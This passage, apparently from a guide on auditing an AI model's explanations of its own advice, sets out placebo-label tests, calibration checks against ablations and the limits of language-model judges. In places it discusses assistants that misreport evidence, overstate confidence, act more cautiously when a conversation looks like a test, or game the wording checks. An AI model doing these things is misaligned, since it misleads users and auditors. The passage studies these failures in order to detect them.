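Failing this test means showing no difference, but a small audit can find no difference simply because it has too little data. Lukassen and colleagues handled this problem by treating effects within roughly 5 percentage points either way as small enough to ignore, then calculating the probability that the true effect was in that range. They required a probability of 95 percent. In one comparison of accuracy it was 34.8 percent, so the data did not show whether there was an effect. Showing that two rates near 50 percent differ by less than 5 points takes about 1,700 explanations per group.

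### Test two: no labels

The auditors now delete the line of labels and ask for the explanation again. The score for each reason is

P(reason | labels shown) − P(reason | no labels).

Eftekharizadeh used the same subtraction to measure how much an expert's endorsement of a wrong option changed models' answers, because the models chose that option about 22 percent of the time without the endorsement.

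Suppose the assistant cites the user's age in 60 percent of its explanations when it is given the label "elderly user". If it cites age in 55 percent without the label, the label adds little, and the company should not present the explanation as a reading of the model's internals. If it cites age in only 5 percent without the label, it is taking the reason from the list of labels, which is a failure unless the list includes an intervention result that supports the reason. Reasons also vary from run to run, so the auditors should ask twice without labels to see how much the reasons change by chance.

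Both scores depend on detecting whether an explanation mentions a reason. Eftekharizadeh searched for word patterns and read every hit by hand. For the main model, 35 of 41 hits were genuine, and the other six came from questions that were about a specialist. A wider search of all 8,464 explanations found eight mentions that the first search had missed. In seven of these, a length limit had cut off the explanation just before the expert's name or title. In a refinancing chat, a search for age could falsely match "retirement account".

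### Test three: claims against the record

The record contains the labels, their scores, and the direction and size of any effect measured in an intervention. A language model extracts each claim from the explanation, and a simple program compares the claim's direction, rank and strength of wording with the record. Pratama and Tseng also check that every factor in the explanation was on the list and that the explanation includes the strongest one. If an explanation fails, they recommend replacing it with a fixed template.

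The score is the share of claims that match, but the auditors should report omissions separately. He and Martens count a value as correct if the text doesn't state it, so a vague explanation can score well. They also found that their extractors sometimes reported errors in texts that had none, and they reduced these false alarms by taking a majority vote among five models. They didn't examine how often faulty texts passed, because checking all the passed texts by hand was impractical.

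Auditors who score strength of wording need a rule for hedged causal claims. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, count "may increase" as correlational because general readers often struggle to tell hedged causal claims from correlational ones. Joshi and colleagues give a hedged claim the same level as an unhedged one. "Your age may have led to this advice" would pass under one rule and fail under the other. Auditors can avoid this conflict by recording the kind of claim and the hedge in separate columns.

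Checking an explanation against the record shows whether the assistant misreported its evidence, but not whether the explanation is correct, because the record may contain a wrong label or no evidence about causes.

### Test four: confidence against fresh interventions

For this test the auditors build a fresh answer key by ablating the labelled features in conversations that the company did not use for training. Then they group the labels by the probability the assistant stated. A reliability diagram plots the share of real causes in each group against the average stated probability, and a calibrated assistant's points lie on the diagonal. The calibration error is the average distance from it,

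Σ (n_b / N) × |share of real causes in group b − average stated probability in group b|,

where n_b is the number of labels in group b and N is the total. The figures below are invented.

| Stated probability | Labels | Real causes | Share of real causes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

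The calibration error is 0.27, so the assistant is badly overconfident. To measure whether its confidence separates causes from non-causes, the auditors calculate the AUC, which is 0.63 here, only modestly better than chance. The two scores call for different repairs. The company could replace each stated probability with the observed share, for example 0.3 for every 0.7. The calibration error on these data would fall to zero, but the AUC would stay at 0.63 because the order of the labels would not change. (The Brier score responds to both properties but does not show which one is at fault.)

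Higher confidence can even go with lower accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues found this when they asked models to spot forecasts based on corrupted data. The rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.44 without explanations and −0.37 with them.

Small groups make the diagram unreliable. If the assistant correctly gives each label in a group a 0.5 chance of being a real cause, the share that are real causes will still differ from 0.5 by an average of about 19 percentage points with four labels and 4 points with 100. Across 500 predictions in ten groups, Pratama and Tseng's loan predictor had a calibration error of 0.117 when they weighted groups by size, but 0.226 when they counted all groups equally. They warn against reading much into the sparse groups at the top.

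Auditors should ask for numbers, because the meaning of a hedge changes with the subject. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* estimated how confident 13 models were, on average, when they used each hedge. These averages differed from the models' confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions of the same kind, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other kinds. The ranking of hedges by confidence was fairly consistent from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out unhedged sentences. Auditors therefore can't assume that "probably" and "possibly" express different levels of confidence.

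### A refinancing explanation that passes one test and fails two

Suppose the assistant writes this explanation:

"I advised you to wait. Detectors labelled 'financial risk' and 'elderly user' were active, and 'financial risk' was stronger. Nobody has tested whether either affected my advice, but I think there is a 70 percent chance that 'elderly user' did."

The explanation passes the comparison with the record. Both labels were on the list, they are in the right order, and the text correctly states that nobody has tested them. The auditors use the other tests to check the 70 percent figure.

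They then replace the label "elderly user" with "self-employed user" in 400 conversations where the "self-employed user" feature was inactive. The assistant gives this placebo label an average probability of 68 percent, against 70 percent for the true label, so it fails the placebo test. Next they ablate the "elderly user" feature in the same 400 conversations, and the advice changes in 28 of them, or 7 percent. The 70 percent the assistant stated is therefore 63 points too high. The assistant also gives that figure nearly every time, so its stated probability doesn't help identify the 28 conversations where the advice changed.

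### How reliable automated judges are

An audit of this size needs language models to read the explanations, and they are much better at some parts of this than others. They can easily find hedges. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, a model found every hedge in 300 hand-checked samples, and 97 percent of its finds were correct. Models can also rate how certain a common hedge sounds. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, ratings from a group of language models correlated with people's ratings at about 0.85.

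Judges do much worse when they have to decide whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims and recorded how often seven judges changed their verdicts. Three people had confirmed which edits made a claim stronger.

| Edit | Verdict changed (percent) |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5 |
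| Removing a condition | 37.9 |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5 |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0 |
| Changing only style, order or format | 2.9 to 8.4 |

The judges missed about four in five removed hedges, although human annotators agreed 85 percent of the time on those edits. The best of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected only half of the edits that made a claim more certain without broadening it. Most of the judges were small, fast models, and a stronger one might do better.

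False alarms are a problem too. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), two PhD students checked 40 verdicts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on whether results supported a claim. The model had called 12 of the claims overstated or contradicted, but at least one student disagreed with each of those 12 verdicts. The students agreed with each other on 30 of the 40 claims, so the task was difficult but doable.

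These results favour limiting the judge to classifying the wording, without seeing the evidence, and having a program compare the class with the record. Wang and Yu trained a small language model for this kind of classification on 3,061 sentences from medical abstracts. It sorted sentences into causal, correlational and neither with an average F1 of 0.89, better than ChatGPT models. It would need new training examples for chat, where causal claims look different.

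Models also miss many causal claims. *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on passages from medical abstracts. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the language models without extra training, found 64 percent of the passages that contained a causal claim, and 70 percent of the passages it flagged contained none. The paper lists two remaining difficulties, among others: implied causes, and causes and effects that appear in different sentences. The causal claim in "You are 74. I would wait before refinancing" is both implied and spread over two sentences. An assistant that has learned to avoid "because" could therefore appear to improve without making fewer causal claims.

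People also find it hard to tell whether a passage contains a causal claim. Kunle-John and colleagues' annotators agreed on 90 percent of passages, but most passages contained no causal claim, so chance alone would produce about 81 percent agreement. Their kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.48. Models also differ from one another. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025), GPT-4o tended to find causal relationships and Falcon-40B tended to find none, so auditors should not compare rates of causal claims from different judges.

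Word counts can mislead because they ignore negation and context. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) found a link between speakers' pessimism and certainty when it used keyword counts. It found no such link when it used a language model that took account of negation and context, and for two speakers it found that pessimism was linked with hedging instead.

Before relying on a judge, the auditors should compare its labels with people's and with those of a trivial rule. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a checking system that agreed with 96 percent of human labels, which was no better than a judge that called every citation real would have done. The researchers then drew a sample of 150 citations with a higher share of fakes and labelled them without seeing the system's evidence. The system's weighted accuracy was 71.9 percent, against 54.6 percent for the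 trivial rule. The system can therefore tell real citations from fake ones, though much less reliably than the 96 percent figure suggested. For the refinancing audit, the sample should include pairs of explanations that differ only in a hedge and pairs that differ only in format.

Such a sample also lets the auditors correct the judge's totals:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

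Suppose the judge detects 80 percent of causal wording and wrongly flags 10 percent of other explanations. True rates of 50 and 40 percent in the two groups would then appear as 45 and 38 percent. Correcting for these errors recovers the true rates, but the smaller difference is harder to detect, so each group needs about 775 explanations instead of 385. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both groups. Those rates could differ if placebo labels lead the assistant to write more awkwardly.

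### Imperfect interventions and models that notice the test

If the company trained the assistant on ablation results and the auditors use the same kind of ablation, the assistant may get credit for reproducing the method's errors. The auditors can check a sample of the explanations with a different edit, such as setting the feature to its average value. When they edit a probe's direction, they need to compare the result with a control probe trained on scrambled labels. They should report the size of every edit.

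Auditors should set the pass marks and the sample size before seeing results, as Eftekharizadeh did. The size of the smaller of the two groups being compared limits what the audit can detect. One of Eftekharizadeh's models resisted the expert in only 389 usable cases, short of the 429 needed for a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect. If 7 percent of labels are real causes, a sample of 400 labels contains only 28 real causes, too few to estimate the AUC precisely.

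An assistant may also hedge more carefully when a conversation looks like a test. Even without such signs, the models in Okumura's experiment were far more cautious in an academic setting than when someone wanted practical advice. The auditors should therefore replay real conversations and ask "why?" as users do, without mentioning evidence or causes. They should not give placebo labels to people who are deciding about a real loan.

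The auditors can then compare the audit with ordinary use. If the assistant uses causal wording in 15 percent of audited explanations with true labels, but in 40 percent of similar explanations to users, the audit results are not representative of what users see. Matching rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because the assistant might recognise only the placebo conversations as tests, since their labels fit the text poorly. To check for this, the auditors can ask people to pick out the placebo versions, then repeat the analysis on the conversations where people could not tell which version was the placebo.
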